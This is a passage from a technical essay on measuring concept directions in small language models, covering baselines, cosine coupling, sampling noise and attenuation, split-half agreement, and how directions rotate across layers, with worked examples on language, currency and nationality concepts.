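The results for Gemma 2 2B support splitting the averages this way. Deng and colleagues found that the main group of features for China was identical in prompts about its capital and its currency. The features for "language" were almost the same for China and Nigeria. So that model seems to combine a reusable part for the country with a reusable part for the kind of fact, at least as sparse autoencoders divide up its activations.

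The country part may carry more than the country's identity. *Is a Prestigious Job the same as a Prestigious Country?* (Libovický, 2023) put 40 European countries into sentences meaning "They come from [country]" in 13 languages, and ran them through four small models that turn a sentence into a single vector. In three of the models, the direction along which the countries varied most separated Eastern from Western Europe in every language, and in the fourth it did so in 85% of them. Position along this direction also correlated with national income, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.79. If the examples in a currency set mostly involve rich countries and those in a nationality set mostly involve poor ones, wealth could affect the coupling between the two.

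Whether the country part counts towards the coupling depends on the baseline. The table below keeps the concept averages fixed, with g = 2 and s = 2, and gives the neutral sentences a part of their own with length n = 1:

| Baseline | Formula | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | g² / (g² + s²) | 0.50 |
| Neutral sentences that name no country | (g² + n²) / (g² + n² + s²) | 0.56 |
| Neutral sentences that name the same countries | n² / (n² + s²) | 0.20 |
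| Average of the other two concepts | g cancels | −0.50 |

Neutral sentences without countries leave the shared part in, so the coupling partly reflects the association of all three topics with countries. Neutral sentences that name a country, such as "They flew over Japan", remove the shared part, so the coupling measures what the topics share beyond the country. Either measurement is reasonable, but a paper that reports a coupling has to specify which one it used. Comparing each concept with the other two can't detect a shared country part, because the coupling is −0.5 for any value of g.

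### Why cosines need lengths

When s rose from 1 to 4 in the example above, the coupling fell from 0.8 to 0.2, although the shared part had not changed. Lowering g from 4 to 1 with s fixed at 2 produces exactly the same fall. Someone who saw only the cosines might therefore conclude in the first case that the concepts had lost what they had in common, but the lengths distinguish the two cases.

| Shared part g | Own part s | Coupling | Length of each vector | Coupling × length² |
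|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.24 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.2 | 4.47 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 4.47 | 16 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 2.24 | 1 |

Multiplying a coupling by the lengths of the two vectors gives g², which is 4 in the first two rows but drops from 16 to 1 in the others.

Activations grow longer with depth, so lengths from different layers need a common scale. Each difference can be divided by the typical length of an activation at that layer, the scale that Scherbakov and colleagues and Sofroniew and colleagues use when they add vectors to a running model. It can also be divided by the spread within each group of sentences, as in a separation score, but Henry warns that a few very large entries can dominate that spread. Another useful check is whether a pattern across layers remains when every vector is scaled to length 1. *Double Trouble* (2026) made this check on bilingual models with 12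 layers, and the differences it studied were still largest in the middle layers.

A vector's length can also expose faulty data. In Henry's original data for exfiltration, the smuggling out of information, about 72% of the sentence pairs had reversed labels. If such errors are spread evenly, the correct and reversed pairs combine to give 0.28 − 0.72 = −0.44 times the true difference. The vector then points exactly backwards, so every coupling has the wrong sign, and taking absolute values would hide the mistake. But the vector would also be less than half as long as it should be, which might make an experimenter suspicious.

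### "French" is a language and a nationality

"They speak French" and "They are French" end in the same word, while "They pay in yen" ends in a word that almost always means money. If the experimenter takes the activation at the last word, this difference determines where the couplings start.

At the embedding, "French" has the same vector in both sentences. GPT-2 also adds a vector for the word's position, which is the same too because "French" is the third word in each. If the data uses one word for each country's language and people, the language and nationality averages are identical. With a shared baseline, their coupling is then exactly 1 because of English vocabulary, not because of any computation in the model.

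Only context can separate "French" the language from "French" the nationality, and because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, that context has to come before the word. In "They speak French", attention can bring information from "speak" to the position of "French", so the average activations for the two meanings can begin to differ. In "French is hard to learn", the activation at "French" can't reflect the words that follow it.

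We can add this to the model by giving language and nationality a second shared part, of length w, for the word itself. Their own parts, of length s, come from context and start at zero. Currency has the country part and an own part of fixed length c, because "yen" already signals money at the embedding. With the baseline at zero, g = 2, w = 2 and c = 3, the couplings are:

| Part from context, s | Language and nationality | Language and currency |
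|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

The coupling between language and nationality should start at 1 and fall steeply as context accumulates, while each one's coupling with currency should start much lower and change less.

Some evidence from GPT-2 small suggests that context separates the meanings of ambiguous words. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) measured distances between activations, defined as 1 minus the cosine. For words with related meanings, the closer match to "French", the average distance rose from 0.064 in the early layers to 0.188 in the middle layers, then fell to 0.153 in the late layers. For words with unrelated meanings, it rose from 0.069 to 0.215, then fell to 0.167. These small distances don't imply couplings near 0.8 or 0.9,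 because they come from raw activations that still include GPT-2's large offset. But they suggest that the coupling between language and nationality should be lowest in the middle layers and rise slightly towards the end.

In Gemma 2 2B, most features for particular countries were present from the first layer, while features for the kind of fact were concentrated in later layers. If GPT-2 small works similarly, all three couplings should fall with depth, because each concept's own part would grow after the shared country part was already in place. *Capsule Lens* (2026) gives a reason to expect the opposite, since it found that concepts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger small model, became more entangled in later layers, especially concepts tied to particular words. A rise in coupling over the last few layers would therefore fit existing results, but a coupling between language and nationality that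 stayed near 1 through the middle layers would count against the prediction that coupling falls with depth.

Taking the activation at a closing full stop instead would remove the guaranteed starting value of 1, but sentences of the same length would then all have the same vector at the embedding. The averages would be equal, so there would be no direction to measure. After one layer the differences may still be tiny, and a cosine between two tiny differences looks just as precise on a graph as any other.

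### Controls that would test the prediction

The verbs alone could produce the drop. "Speak" and "are" differ in many ways unrelated to languages or nationalities, and attention carries those differences to the last word. Matched sentence frames control for this by giving each concept its own frame and a baseline that uses the same frame with a neutral ending, as in "They speak slowly", "They are tired" and "They pay in advance". Subtracting the baseline removes whatever the verb contributes regardless of the ending. Each frame should have several wordings and many neutral endings, so that no single ending affects the baseline much. The coupling between language and nationality will then start slightly below 1, because their baselines differ.

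The experimenter can test whether the shared words are responsible by comparing two groups of countries. In France, Japan and Italy, one English word covers both the language and the people. In Israel (Hebrew, Israeli), Egypt (Arabic, Egyptian) and Kenya (Swahili, Kenyan), the words differ. For this second group, the coupling between language and nationality should start lower and fall less, more like the couplings with currency. If it falls just as steeply, the shared words aren't the explanation.

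To test whether the directions depend on the particular places in the sentences, an experimenter could compute each direction from half the countries and check whether it separates sentences about the other half. Good separation alone wouldn't show that the direction is independent of the countries used to compute it. When Scherbakov and colleagues left out all the stories written by one of their two language models, directions from the other model's stories still sorted the missing ones almost perfectly, but the directions computed from the two sets had a median cosine of only about 0.87.

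So the cosine between the two halves and the coupling across them also matter. If the language direction from one half still has a high coupling with the currency direction from the other, the shared part must come from something more general than particular countries. Given Libovický's results, both halves should have a similar mix of regions and incomes.

For a single coupling across a range of layers, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) recommends computing the cosine within each layer and then averaging the cosines. Averaging the vectors first would mix directions that have rotated between layers, which could hide the relationship between the two concepts.

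Finally, shuffling the labels shows what the design produces when there are no concepts. The experimenter randomly assigns the sentences to four groups of equal size, calls them language, currency, nationality and neutral, and repeats the whole calculation many times. Each group's average will differ from the overall average by a small random error, and these errors will tend to be at right angles, like the vectors in the first example. With a shared neutral group, the shuffled couplings should therefore centre on +0.5 instead of 0, so a real coupling of 0.5 would mean little. If each concept group is instead compared with the other two, the shuffled couplings should centre on −0.5. The real differences should also be much longer than the shuffled ones, since otherwise the sentences give no concept directions to compare.

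## Does another sample give the same direction?

A difference of means computed from other texts would point in a somewhat different direction. The size of this change depends mainly on the number of texts and the distance between the two groups. We can use these two quantities to calculate the expected cosine between the directions from two samples.

### How much agreement to expect

Let δ be the difference of means that unlimited texts would give. An estimate from n texts per group equals δ plus an error. Let V be the variance within a group, summed over all the entries and averaged over the two groups. Averaging n texts divides the variance by n, and each group contributes its own error, so the squared length of the error is about 2V/n.

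Now take two estimates from separate samples. Their errors are independent, so in a space with many dimensions they are nearly at right angles to each other and to δ. Multiplying the two estimates entry by entry and adding up the products therefore gives about |δ|². The squared length of each estimate is about |δ|² + 2V/n, because the error makes it longer. The cosine is the first quantity divided by the second. The separation score S, as Henry defines it, is |δ|/√V, so dividing everything by V gives

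agreement ≈ S² / (S² + 2/n)

A separation score of 0.5 means the two averages are half as far apart as a typical text is from its own group's average. With 20 texts per group, the agreement is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.1) = 0.71, an angle of 44 degrees. With 125 texts per group, it is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.016) = 0.94, an angle of 20 degrees.

| Separation score S | n = 20 | n = 125 | n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
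| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Halving the separation score S quadruples the number of texts needed to reach the same agreement. An agreement of 0.95 requires about 150 texts per group when S is 0.5, and about 600 when S is 0.25.

The separation score measured from a small sample is too high, because the error lengthens the measured difference. Its square is about S² + 2/n rather than S². Two groups of 20 texts with no real difference would still show a score of about 0.32. An experimenter should therefore subtract 2/n from the squared score before using the formula.

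The formula also assumes that the texts are independent and that the errors spread over many dimensions. If most of the variation lies along a few dimensions, the agreement will vary widely from one pair of samples to the next. Directions computed from matched pairs, such as a sentence and its translation, usually agree better than the formula predicts because whatever the two texts share cancels in the subtraction.

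An experimenter with a single dataset can split it in half and compare the directions computed from each half. Because each half has fewer texts, this split-half agreement, r, is lower than the agreement between two full-sized samples. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), which follows from the calculation above, estimates the full-sample agreement from r. For example, a split-half agreement of 0.71 becomes 0.83. With 250 pairs per concept, Henry reported an agreement of 0.970 between repeated estimates.

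### A theorem about the variance

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove part of this result. Concept activation vectors are concept directions by another name, one that comes from research on image classifiers. In their setting, a researcher has a fixed collection of concept examples and compares it with N examples picked at random from the training data. For a difference of means, the total variance of the resulting vector is exactly

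tr(Σ) / N

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the random examples, and its trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of the variances of the individual entries. The theorem requires independent draws from one distribution with finite variance. The result follows because the fixed concept average contributes no variance, and an average of N independent draws has 1/N of the variance of a single draw.

Reusing the same concept examples makes sense when they are scarce, but it leaves out their share of the error in the agreement formula. Suppose S is 0.5 and a researcher has 20 currency texts and unlimited neutral ones. Redrawing only the neutral texts would give an agreement near 1. Drawing 20 new currency texts as well would give about 0.25 / (0.25 + 1/20) = 0.83, the limit set by having only 20 currency texts per sample.

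Wenkmann and Garreau tested the 1/N rule with N between 10 and 300, and found that variance fell roughly as 1/N in every kind of model. They computed 50 vectors at each N and repeated the procedure ten times. They tested models for images, tables and text. The text models were a BERT-based classifier of film reviews and SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, which is slightly above the small range. The concepts for the text models were sets of positive, negative and neutral adjectives.

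They also fitted the curve a/N + b, where b is the variance that would remain however large N became. For differences of means in the BERT classifier, b was below 0.000001. For logistic regression at the same two layers, b was about 0.1, so the probe directions followed the 1/N rule less closely over this range.

### Noise makes concepts look less related

Sampling error lengthens the measured vectors but, on average, adds nothing to the product of two vectors from independent samples. It therefore pulls their coupling towards zero. If r1 and r2 are the agreements of the two directions, then

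measured coupling ≈ true coupling × √(r1 × r2)

If the true coupling between currency and nationality is 0.6 and each direction has an agreement of 0.71, the measured coupling is about 0.6 × 0.71 = 0.43. The measured angle between the two directions is then 65 degrees instead of 53.

Statisticians call this effect attenuation, and the psychologist Charles Spearman published on it in 1904. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses the same relation to check whether noise could explain why irrelevant context throws off different language models on different questions. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) compares the cosine between two directions with their split-half agreement, because even two estimates of the same direction would have a cosine below 1.

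Attenuation is especially misleading in comparisons across layers. If the true coupling is 0.6 everywhere but agreement for both concepts rises from 0.5 in the early layers to 0.9 in the late ones, the measured coupling rises from 0.30 to 0.54. The two concepts would seem to become more alike, although only the noise had changed. Dividing the measured coupling by √(r1 × r2) corrects for this, but the correction is unreliable when either agreement is close to zero, and undefined if one of the two is negative by chance.

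A shared set of neutral sentences changes the calculation, because its error enters both directions with the same sign. For two concepts with the same separation score and a true coupling c,

measured coupling ≈ (c × S² + 1/n) / (S² + 2/n)

With S = 0.5 and n = 20, a true coupling of 0 appears as 0.14, and a true coupling of 0.6 appears as 0.57. Noise now pulls couplings towards 0.5, the value that shuffled labels should give when the neutral group is shared.

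*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared the two designs in OLMo-2 1B, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 16 layers. It used linear probes to find directions for six unrelated concepts, including tense, sentiment and topic. The mean coupling was 0.013 when each concept had its own matched neutral sentences and 0.53 when all six shared one set of 40 neutral statements. Noise may not explain the whole increase, because a shared neutral set also gives every direction a real component in common.

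### Reused texts make directions look stable

Some published stability figures come from comparing an estimate with data already used to compute it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The experiments used layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat, a model well above the small-model range. Each of the 36 datasets covered one behaviour, such as preferring ten dollars now to a hundred dollars next week, and contained pairs made of the same question with opposite answers.

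For each dataset, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs. He then drew 25 subsets at each of several sizes, from 15 to 150 pairs, and measured the cosine between each subset's vector and the reference. For most datasets, the cosine exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150.

The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, so they shared some of its error. The reference also had less noise than a second sample of 100 pairs would have. The noise model above can separate these two effects for a dataset that only just reached 0.90 at 100 pairs:

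| Comparison for a direction from 100 pairs | Expected cosine |
|---|---|
| With 500 pairs that include the 100 | 0.90 |
| With 500 new pairs | 0.85 |
| With 100 new pairs | 0.76 |

By the same calculation, a cosine of 0.95 at 150 pairs corresponds to a cosine of about 0.86 between the directions from two new samples of 150 pairs. These directions are still fairly stable, but reaching a cosine of 0.9 between samples would require more pairs than the published curves suggest.

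Bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from an existing one, also reuses texts. Reblitz-Richardson used it on probes for six kinds of moral content: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each probe learned from 32 pairs of moral and neutral sentences, with activations averaged over all tokens. For every bootstrap sample, Reblitz-Richardson drew 32 pairs with replacement, so that some pairs appeared more than once and others not at all. The retrained probe's direction was then compared with the one from the full set. Two hundred samples gave these mean cosines:

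| Layer of OLMo-2 1B | Lowest of the six concepts | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.740 | 0.793 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.767 | 0.811 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.807 | 0.830 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.809 | 0.836 | 0.82 |
| 15 | 0.803 | 0.852 | 0.83 |

Most values in layers 0 to 5 were between 0.74 and 0.80. From layer 6 on, all were above 0.80 except authority at layer 8 (0.792).

Reblitz-Richardson counts a direction as stable if its bootstrap cosine is above 0.8, which is only a little above the 0.71 that pure noise would give for a difference of means. The direction from a bootstrap sample has the full sample's error plus an equally large error at right angles to it, so under pure noise the two directions are 45 degrees apart, and the cosine of 45 degrees is 0.71. Under the same noise model, a bootstrap cosine of b implies a cosine of 2 − 1/b² between the directions from two new samples, which is 0.44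 for b = 0.80 and 0.55 for b = 0.83. Probe weights may not follow this rule exactly, but 32 new pairs would probably give noticeably different directions even in the later layers.

The mean coupling of the moral concepts at layer 7 also fell, from 0.26 when the probes used all the pairs to an average of 0.24 across the bootstrap samples. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the drop to the noise that resampling adds.

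### Why early layers are less stable

The agreement formula would explain the pattern if the separation score S is lower in early layers. Henry describes directions as noisy or undefined at depths where separation is near chance. With 32 texts in each group, increasing S from 0.3 to 0.5 would raise the agreement from 0.59 to 0.80.

Activations in early layers depend heavily on which words a text contains. One sample of currency sentences might mention yen, wages and banknotes, and another pesos, rent and coins, so their average activations would differ. In later layers, there has been more opportunity to add features that all these sentences share, so the average depends less on particular words. Reblitz-Richardson similarly suggests that directions become better determined as the model's representations become more specialised. The study did not report separation scores, so this explanation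 is untested.

At layer 0, where the directions were least stable, the probes still classified 94 to 100% of test sentences correctly, though each test set had only 16 sentences. Directions were less often stable in the larger model, OLMo-2 7B, where 57% of the combinations of concept and layer passed the 0.8 threshold, compared with 73% in the 1B model.

### Accurate classifiers with unrepeatable directions

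Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) compared accuracy and agreement directly in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*. For English, Hausa and Yoruba, they collected 100 pairs of messages on 25 topics, with one pleased and one annoyed message in each pair. They ran the messages through AfroLlama and three Gemma 4 models, the smallest of which has about 2 billion effective parameters.

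They chose a layer using ten of the topics and measured split-half agreement on the other fifteen, averaging over 100 random splits. All four pairs about a topic went into the same half, so the halves could not agree merely because they shared topics. The ranges below cover the four models, with directions from the last token:

| Language | Split-half agreement | Probe accuracy at the same layer |
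|---|---|---|
| English | 0.74 to 0.87 | 96.7 to 100% |
| Hausa | 0.59 to 0.76 | 76.7 to 86.7% |
| Yoruba | 0.10 to 0.40 | 62.5 to 74.2% |

In the smallest Gemma model, two halves of the Yoruba data gave almost perpendicular directions, with an agreement of 0.10. A probe still classified 62.5% of messages correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Said and colleagues suggest that different topics may contain different clues to sentiment, each enough to classify some messages, but they did not test this. It is also unknown why results differ between languages. Yoruba words split into more tokens than English ones, which could be the cause, but so could differences in grammar or in the amount of training data.

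The agreement figure depends on the choice of topics. When Said and colleagues changed which ten topics they used to select the layer, agreement for Yoruba in the smallest model ranged from −0.12 to 0.28.

Differences of means had higher split-half agreement than probe directions in all 23 comparisons, for example 0.86 against 0.52 for English in the smallest model. The comparison somewhat favoured differences of means, because it used the layers where they had agreed best on the selection topics.

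### A stable direction can measure the wrong thing

High agreement shows that the groups differ along the same line in both samples, but that difference may not be the intended concept. The separation score counts any consistent difference between the groups.

In an extreme case reported by Said and colleagues, AfroLlama's Yoruba sentiment direction at layer 2 had a split-half agreement of 0.943 when activations were averaged over all tokens. They also computed a direction for sentence length by comparing pairs above and below the median word count. Its absolute cosine with the sentiment direction was 0.997, so the supposed sentiment direction was almost entirely a length direction. They accepted a layer only if this overlap was below 0.15, and no layer qualified for this combination of model, language and averaging.

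Currency sentences could have a similar problem if they contain more numbers than the neutral ones. Suppose the part of δ that reflects currency has length 1, and a part at right angles to it that reflects numbers has length 3. With more texts of the same kind, the agreement between samples approaches 1, but the direction's cosine with the currency part approaches only 1/√10, or about 0.32. The experimenter can compute a separate direction for numbers and check how much it overlaps with this one, or put as many numbers in the neutral sentences as in the currency sentences.

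### New texts, new templates and new countries

A second sample of currency sentences can use new wording for the same countries, new sentence templates, or new countries. Whatever the two samples share adds the same quirks to both directions and makes them agree more closely.

Suppose S is 0.5 and half the variance within each group comes from which country a sentence names. Each group has 200 sentences, 20 for each of ten countries, and the countries are chosen separately for each group. Sentences about the same country are not independent, so the agreement formula's figure of 0.96 for 200 independent texts does not apply. New sentences about the same countries would give an agreement of about 0.99, while sentences about ten new countries per group would give about 0.70. More sentences per country could raise the 0.70 only to 0.71, so the experimenter needs more countries.

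If the currency and neutral sentences name the same countries, much of this country variance cancels, but anything specific to the yen or the peso remains. An experimenter who splits the data by country should keep countries that share a currency in the same half when testing the currency direction, and countries that share a language in the same half when testing the language direction. For example, Ecuador and the United States both use the dollar, so separating them would put the same key word in both halves.

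Using a different prompt template can change a direction without making it less useful. Braun built steering vectors from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction or five worked examples. The vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but steered the model about equally well.

To test whether such a difference exceeds the noise, an experimenter can compare the measured cosine with the cosine that attenuation predicts for two samples of the same direction. Said and colleagues did this for messages by Hausa authors and machine translations of the English messages. In the middle-sized Gemma model, the split-half agreements were 0.762 and 0.633. The Spearman–Brown formula raises them to 0.865 and 0.775, and the square root of their product gives a predicted cosine of 0.82. The measured cosine was 0.58, and the 95% interval for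 the shortfall ran from 0.04 to 0.45. Because this interval excludes zero, the translated messages seem to give a different direction.

Translating the Hausa authors' messages into English and back had the opposite result, with a cosine of 0.93, higher than the 0.86 expected from attenuation. The back-translated messages were reworded copies of the originals, so the two directions shared much of their error, which makes rewording alone a weak test of whether another sample gives the same direction.

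Comparing directions from separately written datasets is a much harder test. Reblitz-Richardson compared the moral directions in OLMo-2 7B with directions from published vignettes on the same six concepts, computing both as differences of means. The cosines were between 0.07 and 0.21, which is above the 0.016 typical of random directions at this width but low for two estimates of the same concept. With only five vignettes per concept, noise could explain much of the disagreement. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work on image models that also found low cosines when different example sets represented the same concept.

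## How one concept's direction turns from layer to layer

A concept's direction also changes from layer to layer, usually by more than it would if it were estimated again from a second sample of texts. Henry's *Geometric Evolution Maps* is the broadest measurement of this rotation, tracking 17 concepts through 29 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The concepts include negation, plurality, formality, sentiment, sarcasm and deception, but not language, currency or nationality, so the results are only a rough guide to how a currency direction would behave. The figures below come from the second version of the paper (August 2026), which withdrew several claims made in the first.

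Each concept had about 250 pairs of paragraphs, written by 14 language models. The two paragraphs in a pair shared a topic, but only one was meant to express the concept.

### Cutting a model's depth into regions

The method first computes a difference of means and its separation score at every layer. Henry's *The Concept Allocation Zone*, which covered seven concepts in 35 models, had found that this score often rises and falls more than once across a model's layers. The method therefore finds the score's peaks and divides the model at the lowest point between neighbouring peaks. Each resulting stretch of layers is called a Concept Allocation Zone, or region for short.

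Suppose a model has eight layers with separation scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. The peaks are at layers 3 and 7, and the lowest point between them is at layer 5. The first region runs from layer 1 to layer 5, and the second from layer 6 to layer 8.

A region is a rise and fall in the curve that shows how strongly a concept separates at each layer. Every layer belongs to some region, even if the concept separates weakly there, so a region is not a part of the model devoted to the concept. Concepts had 2.21 regions on average, and one region covered the whole model in 113 of the 493 combinations of model and concept.

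Henry's main measure is the start–end cosine, the cosine between the direction at a region's first layer and the direction at its last layer. Its mean was 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees, when averaged over each concept's regions and then over all 493 combinations. It was below 0.5 in 91.5% of the combinations and below 0.1 in 15.4%.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Start–end cosine | Rotation per layer (1 − cosine) |
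|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt2 (GPT-2 small) | 124M | 12 | 0.103 | 0.586 |
| gpt2-medium | 355M | 24 | 0.104 | 0.502 |
| gpt2-large | 774M | 36 | 0.325 | 0.211 |
| pythia-70m | 70M | 6 | 0.249 | 0.541 |
| pythia-160m | 160M | 12 | 0.421 | 0.396 |
| opt-125m | 125M | 12 | 0.272 | 0.189 |
| gemma-2-2b | 2B | 26 | 0.372 | 0.172 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3B | 36 | 0.489 | 0.185 |

GPT-2 small had the lowest start–end cosine of all 29 models, and Qwen2.5-3B the highest. Neither size nor depth explains the order. The three 12-layer models in the table have cosines from 0.103 to 0.421, and the direction turned about a third as much per layer in opt-125m as in GPT-2 small.

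### How much of the turning is noise

Sampling noise alone probably doesn't explain a cosine as low as 0.285. Noise would keep the cosine below 1 even if the true direction never moved, but Henry reported a split-half agreement of 0.970, averaged over seven models.

In an eighth model, gemma-2-2b, the agreement was only 0.760. The difference between the two members of a pair varies along many more dimensions in this model than in the others, so an average needs roughly 15 times as many pairs as in GPT-2 to reach the same agreement. Gemma-2-2b's start–end cosine of 0.372 therefore probably overstates how far its directions turn.

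The comparison between 0.285 and 0.970 is not quite fair for the other models either. Henry measured agreement at the layer where separation peaks and the direction is easiest to estimate, but a region starts where separation is low. Because the regions cover every layer, 493 of the 1,091 start at the model's first layer. The activation comes from the last token, typically a full stop, and at the first layer information from the rest of the paragraph has had only one step in which to reach that token.

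The attenuation formula gives a rough estimate of how much noise at the start would be needed to explain the whole result. An agreement of 0.970 between halves corresponds to 0.985 between two full samples. If the direction did not turn at all, a cosine of 0.285 would require an agreement of about 0.08 at the start, which means that two samples of 250 pairs would give nearly perpendicular directions there.

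That seems too low. The moral-concept probes in OLMo-2 1B were least stable at layer 0, but even there their agreement is about 0.74 for 250 pairs under the same noise model. At that value, a direction that never turned would still have a cosine of about 0.85 between its start and end. This is only a rough check, because the OLMo figures come from other concepts and from activations averaged over all tokens, but it suggests that most of the measured turn is real.

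Reusing the same texts at both layers can have the opposite effect, making a direction look steadier than it is. If the currency sentences happen to mention banks unusually often, that accident affects the averages at both layers, and the residual stream carries part of it from one to the other. The two sampling errors then point partly the same way. Let ρ be the cosine between the errors, c the true cosine between the two directions, and S1 and S2 the separation scores. With n texts per group,

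measured cosine ≈ (c × S1 × S2 + 2ρ/n) / √((S1² + 2/n) × (S2² + 2/n))

For two layers with weak separation (S1 = S2 = 0.1) and 250 texts per group, this gives:

| True cosine c | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | Similar errors (ρ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.91 |

An experimenter can avoid the problem by computing the start direction from one half of the pairs and the end direction from the other half, so that their errors are unrelated. The usual correction for attenuation, with agreement measured separately at each layer, then accounts for the remaining noise.

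### Wide regions score lower

The start–end cosine also depends on where the region boundaries fall, because a direction can turn further in a region with more layers. Across regions, the cosine had a correlation of −0.53 with the number of layers.

Suppose a concept's direction in each layer has a cosine of 0.9 with its direction in the previous layer, and each turn is at right angles to all the earlier ones. The cosines then multiply, so over a region of 13 layers, which has 12 steps, the start–end cosine is 0.9¹², or 0.28. If a small dip in the separation score splits those layers into regions of seven and six, the start–end cosines are 0.53 and 0.59. The split doubles the average cosine, although the direction turns exactly as before.

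Henry used the software's default settings for finding regions and did not test others. The boundaries also depend on the sample. In a check on eight models, a region ended at the same layer in both halves of the data only 55% of the time. Small differences between models in the table above may therefore reflect how the method divided the layers into regions.

The largest turn between two neighbouring layers is a more reliable measure, because it was almost unrelated to region width (a correlation of −0.07). It averaged 0.380, which is a cosine of 0.62 or an angle of about 52 degrees. So the finding that directions turn a good deal doesn't depend on the regions, though the figure of 0.285 does.

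It is also unclear what the measured directions represent for the three concepts with faulty contrast sets. Human raters accepted only about 63% of the contrasts for causation and deception and 45% for moral value, compared with at least 76% for each of the other 14 concepts. The direction measured for moral value runs from bad to good, and a direction for moral content in general may turn differently.

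### Does the direction settle?

In the first version of the paper, Henry proposed that a direction turns while the model is assembling a concept and then stops turning. The second version retreats from this claim. It measures the cosine between the direction at the end of each region and the direction one layer later. The last region in a model has no later layer, so its cosine is 1 by construction. For the other 598 regions, the average cosine was 0.828, or an angle of about 34 degrees. The direction therefore still turns after a region ends, though less than in a typical step inside a region. The paper does not compare the direction at the end of a region with the direction at the model's final layer.

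Henry calls the first layer after a region the handoff layer, and tested with an intervention whether it is a particularly good place to take a direction from. The intervention removes an activation's component along the direction u by replacing the activation h with

h − (h · u)u

and then measures how much separation remains at the final layer. In 341 of the 493 combinations (69%), removing the direction at the handoff layers reduced separation more than removing it at the peaks did.

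But handoff layers come later than peaks, so the model has fewer layers left in which to rebuild the concept. This could explain why removal works better at handoff layers. Removal also worked better there in 94.5% of comparisons when Henry reran an earlier control, but that control was too badly matched to rule the explanation out. It compared removal at an average of 2.57 handoff layers with removal at a single control layer, which usually came much earlier than the last handoff layer.

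The new version pairs every handoff layer with a control layer at a similar depth. The handoff layers then did better in 263 of 493 comparisons, or 53.3%, which is indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.456). Most of the comparisons had to take at least one control layer from inside a region, because nothing comes after the last region. Even so, the original advantage seems to have come from removing the direction later and in more places, rather than from waiting until it had settled.

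Removing a concept's direction at the handoff layers reduced separation by 66.3% on average, while removing random directions as a control reduced it by 0.07%. The 66.3% average excludes cases where removal didn't reduce separation, most of which were in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 Medium. In GPT-2 small, removal increased separation for 12 of the 17 concepts, and nobody has identified why. GPT-2 small is convenient for an experiment on currency and nationality, but it may not be typical of small models.

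### Turning without losing anything

Later layers can turn a difference of means just by adding to the residual stream, so a low cosine between two layers doesn't necessarily mean that the model has discarded the earlier direction. Suppose the difference at one layer is (1, 0, 0) and later layers add (0, 2, 2). The new difference is (1, 2, 2), which keeps the original 1 but has length 3, so its cosine with the old difference is 1/3, an angle of 71 degrees.

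By the same arithmetic, if a difference grew to 3.5 times its original length and every addition was at right angles to the original, its start–end cosine would be 0.285. Activations as a whole can grow by more than this. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) measured their average length in Gemma 2 27B, which has 46 layers numbered from 0. The average rose from about 940 at layer 0 to 3,300 at layer 12 and 19,400 at layer 31.

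Henry's cosines cannot distinguish adding from replacing, because scaling every direction to length 1 discards the necessary information about length. An experimenter could instead project the later difference, unscaled, onto the earlier direction. In the example, this projection is 1, the original length. It would be 0 if the model had erased the old component and written a new one.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that a transformer's design forces it to represent many features along directions that do not change with context, which at first seems to contradict large rotations. Their argument starts from the parts of the model that read the residual stream linearly, such as the matrix that turns the final activation into scores for the next word. Suppose, in the same example, that one of these parts detects France by multiplying an activation h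 by fixed weights w. For "I went to Paris" and "I visited Marseille" to give the same reading, their activations must have the same projection onto w, but they can differ in any way at right angles to it.

With w = (1, 0, 0), the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 2) both give a reading of 1, although they are 71 degrees apart. Ignoring the rescaling that comes before each reading, a part with fixed weights can therefore detect a concept equally well before and after the concept's difference of means turns by that angle.

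The theorem also applies across contexts, not across layers. Attention heads in different layers have different matrices, so they may read the same concept along different directions. The theorem also assumes that a linear reading of the feature works in every context, so it can't establish that a model represents currency this way.

Saurez and colleagues tested each attention head separately, using its output for a word such as "France" as a direction to classify phrases like "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In GPT-2 small, the best of the 144 heads picked the right country out of five 37.6% of the time (guessing would give 20%) and the right language out of six 88.1% of the time. The language examples come from a multilingual dataset, so each text's words and alphabet probably revealed its language. None of these tests compares directions across layers.

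### Directions can turn while the angles between them stay the same

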